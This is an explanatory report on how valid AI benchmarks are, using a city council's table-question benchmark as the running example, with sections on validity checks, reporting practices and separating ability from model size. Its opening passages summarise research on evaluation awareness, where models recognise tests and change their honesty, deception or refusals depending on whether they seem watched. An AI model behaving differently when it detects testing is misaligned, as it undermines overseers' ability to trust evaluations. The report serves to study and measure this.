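Artificial questions could also mislead if models recognise them as tests and behave differently. For *MoNaCo* (2025), a benchmark of complex questions, 18 graduate students tried to judge where 900 questions from nine benchmarks came from. They judged whether an expert, an ordinary user or a program had probably written each one, and whether the writer already knew the answer. Their judgements of MoNaCo's questions were much closer to those of the natural benchmarks than to those of the artificial ones. The students worked on language processing and data management, so some may have recognised the datasets.

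Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to rate how test-like 746 records of conversations and computer tasks were. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

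A model may still recognise a test that is based on realistic work. Two of the benchmarks used professional tasks and software problems. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind these records, it answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time. When they asked where the same records came from, it gave that answer more than 89% of the time. So the wording of the follow-up question can change whether a model appears to recognise a test.

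Other researchers look for recognition inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate them to some extent in all six models it examined. But benchmark questions usually look different from ordinary requests, so a probe may detect only the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this a central concern.

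Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B. It labelled 98.8% of standard benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary user requests. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite the user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. Making the requests formal without changing their structure had almost no effect.

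When Devbunova trained a new probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The model may therefore represent the purpose of a prompt, or the probe may have learned to recognise the four sources instead, since its training data included examples from all of them.

Rewriting a prompt to look less like a test can change how models behave. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and Hong, 2025) reports that this kind of rewriting increased honesty by about 13%, reduced deception by about 25% and increased refusals by about 13%. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which test-like wording led to longer explanations, more caution and stricter formatting, but did not necessarily improve performance.

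These findings concern behaviour and style, so they don't show that a model reads a table more accurately when it recognises a test. For factual questions with a fixed answer key, the larger risk is probably that the benchmark's explicit wording makes the task easier. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a model the same request, with the same details, in benchmark and chat formats.

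### Four checks on a table benchmark

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as depression. Alaa and colleagues adapt several of the psychologists' checks to AI benchmarks. A city council, for example, might want an assistant for its budget tables and have a benchmark of generated questions about them.

Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. A review of one widely used depression questionnaire found that it covered six of nine diagnostic criteria fully and two partly, but left out agitation. The council's benchmark might cover lookups and totals but leave out follow-up questions or requests for figures the council doesn't publish. To find such gaps, the builder needs a list of requests from outside the benchmark, such as emails to the finance office. Comparing the benchmark only with the operations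 SQL offers would not reveal these gaps.

To check convergent validity, the council would compare the benchmark with another test of the same ability. For example, staff who haven't seen the tables could write a second set of questions. If both sets rank systems in the same order, how the first set was made probably matters little for choosing between them. The second set has to be made differently enough, since two benchmarks generated from SQL could agree only because they share an artifact.

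Scores on a test should also correlate less with tests of different abilities than with tests of the same ability, which is called discriminant validity. If scores on the budget questions correlate as strongly with a general knowledge quiz as with another table test, the benchmark may be measuring knowledge. The required output format may also affect scores. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured format, which some models struggle to produce. The council could test formatting separately, or let systems try again when only the format is wrong.

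Criterion validity is the kind of validity most relevant to real use, because it concerns whether scores predict an outcome people care about. The council could give several systems to its staff for a month, check how often each provides the right figure, and compare the results with the benchmark scores. Users' ratings alone wouldn't be enough, since people may like a confident wrong answer. Three systems would be too few, because two unrelated tests would put them in the same order by chance one time in six.

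### What benchmark builders report

Few benchmark builders provide this much evidence. For their review, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 articles from leading conferences. Of these articles, 46 had two reviewers, whose agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition of what they were measuring. Although 78.2% gave a definition, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Table understanding", for example, could mean finding a cell, doing a calculation or detecting that the table doesn't contain the answer. A benchmark that tests more than one of these should report a score for each, since a system can be good at one and bad at another.

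Benchmark builders often chose items for convenience. They took all their items from readily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% of cases involved any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

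Few benchmark builders report a margin of error, and even a correct one covers only the chance variation from drawing questions from the same source. If a program generated the council's questions, a margin of two points doesn't account for the difference between those questions and the residents' own. Generating more questions would shrink the margin without making the benchmark more relevant.

Only about 35% of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

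### Separating ability from model size

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate even when the benchmarks measure different skills, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If each benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with model size and the two have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A benchmark builder could easily mistake this for evidence that both measure the same skill.

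Kearns (2025) proposes a way to deal with this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. When researchers apply these to language models, the main "ability" they find largely reflects model size. Computer scientists have instead used observational scaling laws, which predict performance on new tasks from a few numbers that summarize benchmark scores. This approach ignores measurement error, so researchers who use it can mistake quirks of the original benchmarks for abilities.

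Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities model". In outline, it has two steps:

ability = effect of size + other differences between models

score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and it removed the dominant factor that had been a proxy for the language models' size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

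For table benchmarks, this means that agreement between scores on generated questions and scores on real ones is more convincing among models of similar size. If one of two models of the same size scores higher on both the council's generated questions and the staff's questions, size can't be the explanation. But Kearns's method can't replace a comparison with real use, because it predicts scores on other benchmark tasks, which may share the same artificial features. It also needs results from many models of known size, and companies often don't publish the size of their best models.

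### Matching the evidence to the claim

A claim that a system will serve its users well requires more evidence that the test questions resemble those users ask than a claim that the system lacks a skill does. The table lists the evidence required for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed about how the benchmark was made |
|---|---|
| System A beats system B on these questions | Both systems had the same questions, evidence and scoring. Neither had seen the answers or helped to write the test. Reviewers checked the key, especially where the systems disagree, and the gap exceeds the margin of error. |
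| The system lacks skill S | The questions are clear and require S, and people can answer them. Reviewers checked that the failures don't come from the format, the scoring or a wrong key. |
| The system has skill S | The builder defined S and covered its main varieties, including rare ones. Tests for shortcuts found no easier route to the answers. Results agree with a differently built test of S, and model size or general knowledge doesn't explain the agreement. |
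| The system will serve these users | The requests come from these users or people like them, and include vague, unanswerable and follow-up questions in realistic proportions. The databases are as large and untidy as the users' own. In a trial, benchmark scores predicted whether users got what they needed. |
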